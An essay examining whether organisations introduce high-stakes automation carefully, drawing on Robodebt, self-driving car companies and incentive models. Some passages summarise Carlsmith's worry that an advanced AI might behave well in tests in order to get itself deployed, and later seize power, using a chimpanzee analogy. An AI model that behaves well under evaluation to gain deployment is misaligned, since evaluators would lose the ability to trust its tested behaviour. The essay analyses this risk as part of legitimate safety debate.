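# Do organisations deploy dangerous automation carefully? The record of automated systems given high-stakes authority without safeguards

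## What the assumption says and how a record can test it

The caution assumption holds that organisations will not give an automated system high-stakes authority until they have good evidence that it is safe enough. People often use it in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), usually to reassure. They argue that a dangerous system can do only limited harm if its owners test it, confine it and keep a person in charge. Because the assumption is about how organisations behave, we can test it against what they have done. Welfare agencies, trading firms, aircraft makers and armies have all handed consequential decisions to automated systems, and inquiries, courts and researchers have since reconstructed what many of them did beforehand.

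The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the assumption in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He called scenarios in which an AI wrecks the world by taking a human-given goal too literally "self-refuting", because they require humans clever enough to design an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works".

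No record can test that sentence as it stands, because nobody has built an all-powerful machine and had to decide what to let it control. But Pinker's confidence rests on a broader view of how modern societies handle technology, and that view also predicts how workplaces will handle ordinary machines.

### Three claims to check

The first prediction is that organisations test systems before giving them authority. Pinker writes that AI, like any other technology, is "tested before it is implemented". Checking this means looking for tests done before the launch and comparing their conditions with real use. A trial on tidy historical files is weak evidence of how a system will handle incomplete ones.

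A second claim is that organisations give a system more authority only as it proves reliable. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out this claim in full and compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that a system must perform well "in less critical contexts" before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. A record can test this claim by comparing what the system handled in its last trial with what it handled in its first week of full operation. An organisation that goes from a few hundred cases to a whole country has not expanded the system's authority gradually, even if the trial went well.

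The third claim is that organisations stop a system when harm appears. The Institute gives the example of a robot that ignores traffic laws or steals when someone sends it to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". The Institute thinks this behaviour would bring "immediate shutdown and redesign". The relevant evidence is how long the organisation took to stop the system after the first credible report of harm, and what it did in the meantime.

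One of these claims can be false while another is true. One organisation may test thoroughly and then ignore complaints for years, while another launches without testing and withdraws the product within the hour. The claim about stopping also depends on somebody noticing the harm and on the news reaching somebody who can act. One wrong letter among thousands of correct ones is harder to notice than a robot that steals, and the organisation that sent the letter is especially likely to miss it.

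### Terms

An automated system is any software or process that uses computation to determine an outcome or to make or aid a decision. This is roughly the definition in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which excludes background computing such as web hosting and data storage. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, prefers a narrower definition that excludes software which helps officials decide without effectively replacing them. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, lists uses ranging from software that makes the final decision, to software that recommends one, to software that only guides an official through the facts and the law. The broad definition is better for testing the caution assumption, because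 whether a tool merely helps is often in dispute. An official with two minutes per file, for example, may treat a recommendation much like a decision.

Authority is the power of a system's output to take effect, either directly or because people routinely act on it. A trading program that sends its own orders has direct authority. The routine kind is harder to see. In Germany, the agency SCHUFA computes credit scores and passes them to lenders, but does not itself refuse anyone a loan. A credit score is a type of risk score, a number that a system gives to a person or case and that helps decide whom to investigate, refuse or act against. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is already an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied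 on a finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling interprets one article of one law, but its method works generally. What people do with a system's output is better evidence of its authority than its official description.

Authority is high-stakes when a wrong output can cost someone a living, their liberty, a great deal of money or their life.

The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, which may not be the one that built it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also separates these roles. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a deployer uses a system "under its authority", while a provider develops or commissions the system and supplies it under its own name. The distinction matters for caution because the builder may know about a flaw that the deployer doesn't. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer* adds that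 using a system may affect people other than the deployer. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an output before it takes effect, though many writers use the phrase more loosely, for any degree of oversight. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that run with no human involvement. Even a person who must approve each output may do so without really examining it, which is called rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with automation bias may examine the output closely and still defer to it, so giving reviewers more time helps with rubber-stamping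 but may do little to reduce automation bias.

### Five safeguards

If an organisation is careful, its care should show up in what it puts around the system. Five safeguards cover most of what that could mean:

1. Realistic testing before use. A driving test takes place in traffic and not in an empty car park.
2. Limits on the size and speed of action. A cash machine pays out only so much per card per day.
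3. A person with the time, information and power to refuse. A pharmacist reads the prescription, can ring the doctor and may decline to fill it.
4. A way for those affected to contest the result. A driver with a wrongful parking fine can send a photograph of the valid ticket to someone able to cancel the fine.
5. A means of stopping the system when harm appears. An escalator has a red button at each end.

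Very little of this is specific to AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for tests of whether a technology works in its real-world context, prompt access to a person who can fix errors, and the option not to deploy a system or to remove it from use. The Knight First Amendment Institute recommends circuit breakers, which halt operations automatically when a measure crosses a safety threshold. Dobbe (2022) writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that human operators need enough time and feedback to act, preferably in small steps, and need to see a reversible error before its consequences become unacceptable. The Australian royal commission on Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme, wanted a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed and a plain-language notice that automation is in use, as quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.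 Some of these ideas have since become legal duties. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary of the AI Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, have trained people oversee them and suspend use when it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

The standard that governments wrote down in the 2020s is older than their documents, which makes it fairer to apply to older systems. Dobbe's chapter passes on lessons that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson published in 2012, when her field had already studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy links its principles to a 1973 report by a US government advisory committee. That report dealt with personal records, so it is a reasonable basis for judging a welfare agency but not a trading firm.

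Not every system needs all five safeguards. Software that adjusts an aircraft's controls many times a second cannot wait for a person to approve each adjustment, so the lack of approval should not count as negligence. Such a system should be judged on whether something else serves the same purpose, such as a tight limit on how far the software can move the controls or a switch within the pilot's reach.

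The safeguards also depend on one another. When a system wrongly flags an honest claimant as a fraud (a false positive), the deployer's own figures count the case as one more fraud found. Unless the claimant can object and somebody reads the objection, the deployer may never learn that there is harm to stop. Safeguards can also weaken over time. One lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom Dobbe cites, observed that defences are likely to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. A safeguard that worked at launch may therefore still be official policy three years later but no longer work in practice.

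### Why simple rules count

Many of the systems in the record did fixed arithmetic or followed rules that people had written in full, and learned nothing from data. Such software would not count as AI under the AI Act, whose definition, in the European Commission's text of *Recital 12*, leaves out systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". Even systems that make predictions about people are often simple. The Knight First Amendment Institute refers to a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, most of which relied on decades-old statistics, chiefly regression, a method that fits a weighted formula to past cases. The Institute reads this as a sign of caution, since complex models are harder to test. That may be part of the explanation, but an organisation can give sweeping powers to an old formula without testing it, so the age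 of the method is weak evidence of care.

Some experts object to drawing lessons about AI from cases like these. Anton van den Hengel (2023), director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, objected after the royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that estimated people's debts from averaged income. He said the scheme used no AI and that automation only applied ordinary human decisions at scale.

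He is right about the technology, but the caution assumption is a claim about human decisions, above all the decision to let an output take effect without enough checking. An organisation faces that decision whether its software calculates averages or learns from data. The royal commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage that IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes. Carney holds that Robodebt was automated decision-making because it issued notices without human decision-makers.

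Simple systems are useful evidence because technical difficulty can't explain why an organisation skipped a basic check on one. Nobody can fully predict how a large learned model will behave, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that a yearly average misstates what a seasonal worker earned in a particular fortnight.

People may have skipped the check on simple systems because the software looked harmless, and the same organisations might be stricter with a machine they feared. Evidence from simple systems therefore applies most directly to automation that its deployer considers routine. Aircraft and weapons are a better test of whether organisations take more care when the danger is visible.

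### "No one" and "usually"

Some people who rely on the caution assumption mean that no one will deploy a dangerous system recklessly, while others mean that organisations usually will not.

Pinker's claim that the scenario is "self-refuting" holds only if "no one" would hand over control without testing. If a few organisations would, the scenario is unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but not self-refuting. The Knight First Amendment Institute says it is describing a "median outcome", which is a claim about what usually happens, but it also calls earned trust "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", which comes close to Pinker's "no one". Pinker's own view of AI developers may have shifted since 2019. He was among the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety announced on 18 November 2026 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).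 The statement accuses the AI company Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power".

One good counterexample refutes the claim that no one would recklessly deploy dangerous automation. It needs a system with real authority over something important, a deployer that went without safeguards it could have had, and stronger evidence than an accusation, such as an inquiry's findings or the deployer's own papers. Harm alone is not enough, because careful organisations can also have accidents. Nor is harm required, because carelessness does not always cause it. Since "reckless" is a stronger word than "careless", it also matters whether the people in charge knew of the danger or could easily have found out.

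Counterexamples alone cannot refute a claim about what organisations "usually" do. Refuting it requires a rate, the number of careless high-stakes deployments divided by the number of all high-stakes deployments. Twenty careless deployments would refute the claim if there were forty deployments in all, but not if there were 20,000. A collection of scandals includes only some of the careless deployments and doesn't show how many deployments there were in total. It also suffers from a selection effect, because the cases we hear of differ from those we don't, and estimating the rate despite this is hard. Confident statements on either side tend to lack a count. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asserted that organisations use protective practices "too rarely and unevenly", while the Knight First Amendment Institute expects them to be the norm, but neither gives a figure.

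Even without a rate, comparing cases can be informative. If safeguards are consistently weaker where outsiders are the ones harmed by failures, or stronger where a regulator can ground the fleet, that helps to predict what a new deployer will do. How reassuring it is that organisations are usually careful also depends on the worst that can happen. One careless deployment in a thousand would be acceptable for software that issues parking fines, but the same rate across several thousand deployments of a system whose failures nobody can reverse would mean several careless ones.

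## The case that organisations introduce dangerous automation carefully

People who expect organisations to automate carefully think that engineers, regulators, customers and courts have spent a century penalising carelessness, and that organisations have adapted, whether or not their managers are good people.

### A century of falling accident deaths

Pinker bases his confidence about AI on the history of accidents. Around 1900, he writes, Western societies tolerated "shocking rates of mutilation and death" in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and new designs. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have since fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their highs in the first half of the 20th century. Pinker expects AI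 to become safer in the same way, because engineers develop technology in small steps and keep adjusting it for safety after they release it. Anyone who fears that engineers will suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world has to explain why they would abandon habits formed over a century.

The argument does not depend on every firm being prudent, since inspectors, professional norms and earlier lawsuits also constrain the imprudent ones. But the figures mostly measure how societies respond to accidents. Engineers can learn from accident statistics only after accidents have happened, and the high death rates at the start of Pinker's comparison came from machines that organisations had already deployed. The decline is therefore good evidence that organisations and regulators learn, but weaker evidence that the first organisation to use a new kind of machine takes care.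 Such care matters most when the first failure could be very large.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes, and then argues against, a version of the case that relies more on self-interest than on safety culture. If engineers could not make planes reliable, people would not fly, and nobody would have a reason to build large fleets. By the same reasoning, an AI system that often did something other than what its users wanted would be a bad product, and its makers would have to fix it or lose their customers. This incentive should be strongest when the buyer is also the person in danger, as an air passenger is, and can tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

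### Speed limits on consequential work

"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most developed version of this case. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the slow process by which people and organisations come to rely on those products. It argues that although new methods can arrive quickly, reliance grows slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because of "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks".

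Their account of self-driving cars shows how such a limit works. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. A chess program can go through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself, but for cars it took more than two decades because developers could not scale up each round far beyond the last without endangering people.

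Regulators enforce many of these limits. The essay cites the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. Other limits come from the technology, since a complex model can do well in its developer's tests and badly in use, as Epic's sepsis-detection tool did in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to prevent much of the careless deployment: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." For these reasons, they see it as "a fundamental feature" of adoption, rather than luck, that systems earn trust gradually.

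They put little faith in having a person approve every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, they argue, so the person ends up rubber-stamping or the organisation loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers like those that markets adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010. A fair test of their view should therefore give more weight to testing, limits and ways to stop a system than to whether somebody signed off each output.

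### What the view leaves out and what it concedes

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Careless use of a targeting system would therefore not contradict their predictions, but it would be evidence against the broader assumption that all organisations, including militaries, introduce dangerous automation carefully.

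They also accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, with examples including American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and the early aviation industry. Companies in these industries could push the cost of accidents on to other people, and customers and workers found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was. Once regulation makes companies bear that cost, the essay says, "the race goes away". It makes a similar concession about social media, where market forces arguably failed to protect the public and regulators were slow to act. The essay's explanation is that researchers still dispute what harm a recommendation algorithm does, whereas investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, which damages the maker's reputation at once.

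With these concessions, the claim is that organisations will be careful where failures are easy to trace and somebody penalises the organisation for them. This is narrower than the phrase "a fundamental feature" suggests, but it still covers transport, medicine and much of the rest of the regulated economy.

In September 2025 the two men used AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter named after the essay, to answer the common objection that people were already adopting AI very fast, even in risky professions. They replied that millions of people can have access to a tool without relying on it. A survey by the American Medical Association had found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation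 all discourage doctors from going much further. The reply is a good reason not to treat adoption figures alone as evidence of reliance, but a 2024 survey is weak evidence of how doctors use the much stronger systems of late 2026.

They also described their framework as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and the two are easy to confuse. In November 2025 they joined the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in a statement of shared views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records their agreement that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. The two camps have very different expectations, so their agreement shows how widely people accept this rule. The caution assumption, however, is about whether organisations will follow the rule, which is a separate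 question.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also described the limits of their argument. In May 2026 they pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt a tool slowly, so careful organisations are no protection against criminals with the same software. They added that the transition to AI would not be smooth by default. In 2025 they had said that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems began improving themselves. According to the joint statement, their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy within a decade AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

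### Four companies and their cars

Self-driving cars are the best evidence for this view, because several companies attempted the same dangerous task in the same years with different degrees of care. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that Waymo has a strong safety culture and deploys conservatively. It describes Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and the safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit as "notoriously lax".

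Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, which they consider a weakness in the safety data, but this also limits what the system can do. Waymo spent eleven years on development and then expanded city by city, which is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations do.

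Uber tested its self-driving cars on public roads with a person at the wheel who was supposed to intervene. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was the main safeguard, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little to check that its operators were watching the road. Uber suspended its tests after the death and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

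Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's engineers had designed the car to pull over after a collision as a safety measure, but doing so made her injuries worse because the software had misjudged the type of collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

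Tesla sells driver-assistance software to the public and also runs a robotaxi service. The assistance software relies on the customer to stay alert and be able to take over at any moment. This is a weak safeguard, as IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such systems can tire drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Tesla began its robotaxi service with employees on board. In January 2026 it had 30 to 40 cars in Austin with people ready to take over, and was starting to try the cars without them, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). In October NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice from the federal road safety regulator, put the number of 2026-model Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000. Tesla did start with a small, supervised fleet, which fits the view that organisations introduce dangerous automation carefully, but the fleet then grew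 roughly 25-fold in nine months, leaving much less time to learn from each stage than Waymo took.

### Injuries and deployments in late 2026

Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's own safety page, which it updates as it files crash reports with the regulator, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table combines the page's figures with those from the insurers' study, for which Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates.

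| Type of crash | Period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | To June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | To June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The insurers' figure is the more independent one, though it rests on judgement. Companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so IIHS researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all companies. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving themselves, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was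 small.

Waymo adjusts its injury comparison for unreported human crashes and for the streets its cars use most, and concedes that no comparison is perfect. The result for serious injuries rests on few events, roughly three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58, but the choice of method can't easily explain a gap that large. The record has not obviously worsened as the fleet has grown. In Los Angeles, Waymo crashes tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

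Outsiders cannot calculate the same rates for the other companies, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage those numbers do not show which company's cars were safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that Cruise had worse safety outcomes may well be right, but it is not based on a comparison of crash rates.

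Tesla's crash count also sounds worse than the details suggest. Its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board. The October notice from NHTSA concerns a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. The notice lists no crashes or injuries, and the regulator had not yet decided whether the allegation deserved a full investigation.

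The assistance software has a much heavier toll. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes and noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that the software was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and Tesla's customers drive many miles. Tesla advertises that its software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), argues that crashes are rising faster than miles. Without independent mileage data, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two claims.

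### Did safety decide who succeeded?

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that market success among the four companies "has been strongly correlated with safety", and they think safety was a cause of that success. If they are right, the case is much stronger, because firms would have a commercial reason to be careful even when nobody inspects them.

Cruise fits their explanation best. After a woman was badly hurt in an accident, the state took away the permits Cruise needed to sell rides. General Motors said it left the business because of the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition, but Cruise would have been in a better position on both counts if it had kept operating. Safety did affect success here, largely through a regulator. Yet in August 2023, less than two months before the accident, California's Public Utilities Commission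 had voted to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, so it did not treat the careful company differently from the aggressive one until somebody had been hurt.

Uber is a weaker example. More than two and a half years passed between Herzberg's death and the sale, and by then Uber was losing money and cutting costs during the pandemic. The essay says only that safety was "a factor" in Uber's case.

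Waymo's success has other possible causes. It started early and had a very rich parent company, so it could afford years of testing without revenue. The same money would have helped it outlast its rivals whether or not passengers cared about safety. Better engineering could also have produced both the low crash rate and the popular service. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

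An aggressive company with plenty of money would make a better test, and Tesla comes closest. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was not yet clear how much Tesla's attitude to safety would harm the company. At the end of 2026 Tesla still faces federal scrutiny and is expanding its robotaxi service. That expansion doesn't refute their argument, since Cruise was also expanding until weeks before it lost its permits. But their evidence consists of one clear case of a company that lost its market over safety, one doubtful case, and Tesla, which is undecided.

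It is also unclear how customers would reward safety when they cannot compare crash rates. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". Cruise lost its permits after a single accident. A company that fears losing its own permits has good reason to avoid any crash that might make the news. Crashes on public roads are hard to hide, so this is fairly close to having a good reason to be safe.

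Narayanan and Kapoor describe three of the four companies as aggressive or lax in putting their cars on public roads. Their best evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that careful companies tend to last than for the claim that companies start out careful.

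## Two opposing cases: incentives override caution, or caution depends on who pays

Narayanan and Kapoor can explain why careless car companies fail, but they say less about why those companies were careless. People who doubt the caution assumption have two explanations. On the incentives view, the gains from deploying a system, and the fear of losing them to a competitor, override whatever caution an organisation has. On the who-pays view, organisations are about as careful as their own losses require, so they guard their own money much more closely than other people's.

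### Systems that look good enough to use

Carlsmith accepts much of the argument from self-interest, and he thinks even reckless organisations would test a system extensively before using it. But he worries that a system can behave well through long testing and still fail badly afterwards. Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, especially when the world is changing quickly or nobody understands in detail how the system works. Meanwhile, as people see from its good results how much profit, power or public benefit it could bring, they find it harder to hold back from using it.

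Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, engineered to be cleverer than people. Scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food for intellectual work. The chimpanzees would seize power in some circumstances, but they can also design vaccines and plan winning election campaigns. Carlsmith expects that once a pandemic breaks out, or one candidate starts using the chimpanzees, people will find it very hard to leave them in the laboratory.

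Competition strengthens the incentive to deploy early. Safety work takes time away from making a system more capable, so an organisation that would have tested for another year may stop early if it expects a competitor to launch first, and the competitor may then do the same. Each organisation also considers mainly its own losses, as polluters do with carbon emissions. As more organisations become able to build the system, the chance grows that at least one is overconfident or indifferent to the danger.

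Carlsmith does not claim that this must happen. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have set a high minimum standard. His argument is a reason to expect careless deployment where no such standard exists. Part of it applies only to advanced AI, because he fears that a system might behave well in tests in order to get itself deployed, which income-averaging software cannot do. Older cases can still show whether organisations mistake a good trial for proof of safety, and whether competition shortens the trial.

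### When one careless organisation is enough

Suppose that n organisations could each deploy a dangerous system, that each does so with probability q, and that their decisions are independent. All of them hold back with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one deploys the system with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is about 88% when q = 0.1 and n = 20. Most organisations are careful in this case, with 18 of the 20 holding back on average, but at least one probably still deploys the system. If q were 0.01, the chance would be 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200.

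Independence is the weak assumption here, because organisations answer to the same regulators, buy from the same suppliers and watch one another. If all 20 followed a single regulator who allowed deployment one time in ten, the chance of at least one deployment would be 10%, but all 20 would deploy at once when the regulator got it wrong. Suppose instead that the shared influence is weaker, and each organisation deploys with probability 0.01 in strict times and 0.19 in lax times, which are equally common. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one deployment falls to 58%, from 88% if the decisions were independent. One organisation's launch can also push competitors to deploy sooner, and a public disaster can deter them.

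The 88% matters most when the system could harm everyone. By contrast, if one welfare agency in 20 is careless, claimants at the other 19 are no worse off.

The few careless adopters may also matter because they move first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, objects that they consider only "the most conservative actors", while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys sepsis-prediction software holds long meetings, pays millions, hires experts to install it and trains its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants to use a chatbot can just open it. The reply cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites the untested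 update that turned the chatbot Grok abusive in July 2025.

The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters, not hospitals and law firms. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week, and the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

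Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and reliance answers only part of this objection. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, but when doctors adopt a chatbot on their own, nobody at the hospital has tested it or decided how far to trust it. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly slow down institutions, and staff can go around them.

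Self-driving cars are evidence against the idea that the most aggressive companies always set the pace. Uber and Cruise both left the business, while Waymo is still expanding. The idea is more plausible where failures are less visible than a crash and no regulator can withdraw a permit.

### Why a known danger may not deter

The argument so far leaves open the possibility that organisations don't realise their systems are dangerous. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people could have good personal reasons to deploy an AI system even if they knew it might contribute to human extinction.

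In one of its examples, somebody can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about this. But one legal case adds very little to the problem, and hiring the human would cost $9,900 more. In another example, somebody must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it threatens everyone. This person values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore worth less than a tenth of their career to them, and calling off the project would damage their career by more than that.

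The expected loss shrinks further if other people would deploy the system anyway, because then holding back prevents almost nothing. Elon Musk gave roughly this reason in 2025 for developing AI despite his fears, saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think such reasoning contributes but is not the main reason most AI companies carry on.

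Fear of the technology can make a race to deploy it worse. In the mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that believes itself safer than its rival becomes more willing to deploy first as the disaster it fears gets larger. A planner who had no rival and cared about everyone's welfare would not face that pressure.

These arguments show that knowing about a danger may not be enough to stop someone, but not how often people go ahead. AI Impacts also describes individuals choosing alone, whereas an organisation may have a board, an insurer and staff who object. And the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway applies only when somebody else could. A national welfare agency has no competitor waiting to send the same letters to the same people, so if it is careless, pressure to save money would be a better explanation than racing.

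### The deployer's share of the loss

A short inequality expresses the who-pays view. A deployer goes ahead when

G > s × p × H

where G is the deployer's gain, p is the probability of failure, H is the total harm a failure would do, and s is the share of that harm that the deployer itself bears.

Suppose a system would bring its deployer $100 million but has a 10% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so a deployer that had to pay for all of it would not launch. If the deployer pays for only a tenth of the harm, its expected cost is $50 million and launching makes sense for it, but other people face an expected loss of $450 million. The deployer breaks even when its share of the harm, s, is 0.2. A law that raised its share to a quarter would increase its expected cost to $125 million, so launching would no longer make sense, even with the same technology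 and managers.

The same reasoning applies to each safeguard. Suppose a realistic test would halve the chance of failure and so prevent $250 million of expected harm. A deployer that bears a tenth of the harm would save only $25 million, so it would pay for the test if the price were $10 million but not if it were $30 million. The who-pays view therefore predicts that almost every deployer will take some care, but too little where outsiders bear most of the loss.

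A company's share of the loss tends to shrink as the possible harm grows, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth $200 million bears at most 4% of a $5 billion disaster. Very large disasters can be an exception if they would also kill the decision-makers, and Carlsmith counts this personal risk as a reason for caution that polluters don't have.

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, notes that insurers have often promoted safety because they pay for fires and explosions. It then describes a large reinsurer, an insurer of other insurers, that found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies. The company hired more traders, cut its number of property inspectors and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up overly risky buildings, which brought in more premiums to trade with. Losses from fires and explosions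 rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and the public bore the rest of the harm. The article does not name the company, so the account is hard to check. If accurate, it supports both views, because the reinsurer had more to gain from carelessness while other people still bore much of the damage.

An organisation can also reduce its share of the losses after a failure by blaming somebody junior. According to *Accidents, Normal*, investigators generally blame operators first, which spares the organisation an expensive redesign. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took the blame for reducing the flow of emergency cooling water, although they had been trained to do so.

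Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reasoning, as their explanation of safety races in factories and mines showed. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also apply it to countries, arguing that governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mainly on the country that built it. The two sides disagree about how often deployers bear most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and markets to make deployers bear it in most consequential work, while supporters of the who-pays view expect many exceptions, especially where the victims are poor or far away.

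### When the deployer misjudges the danger

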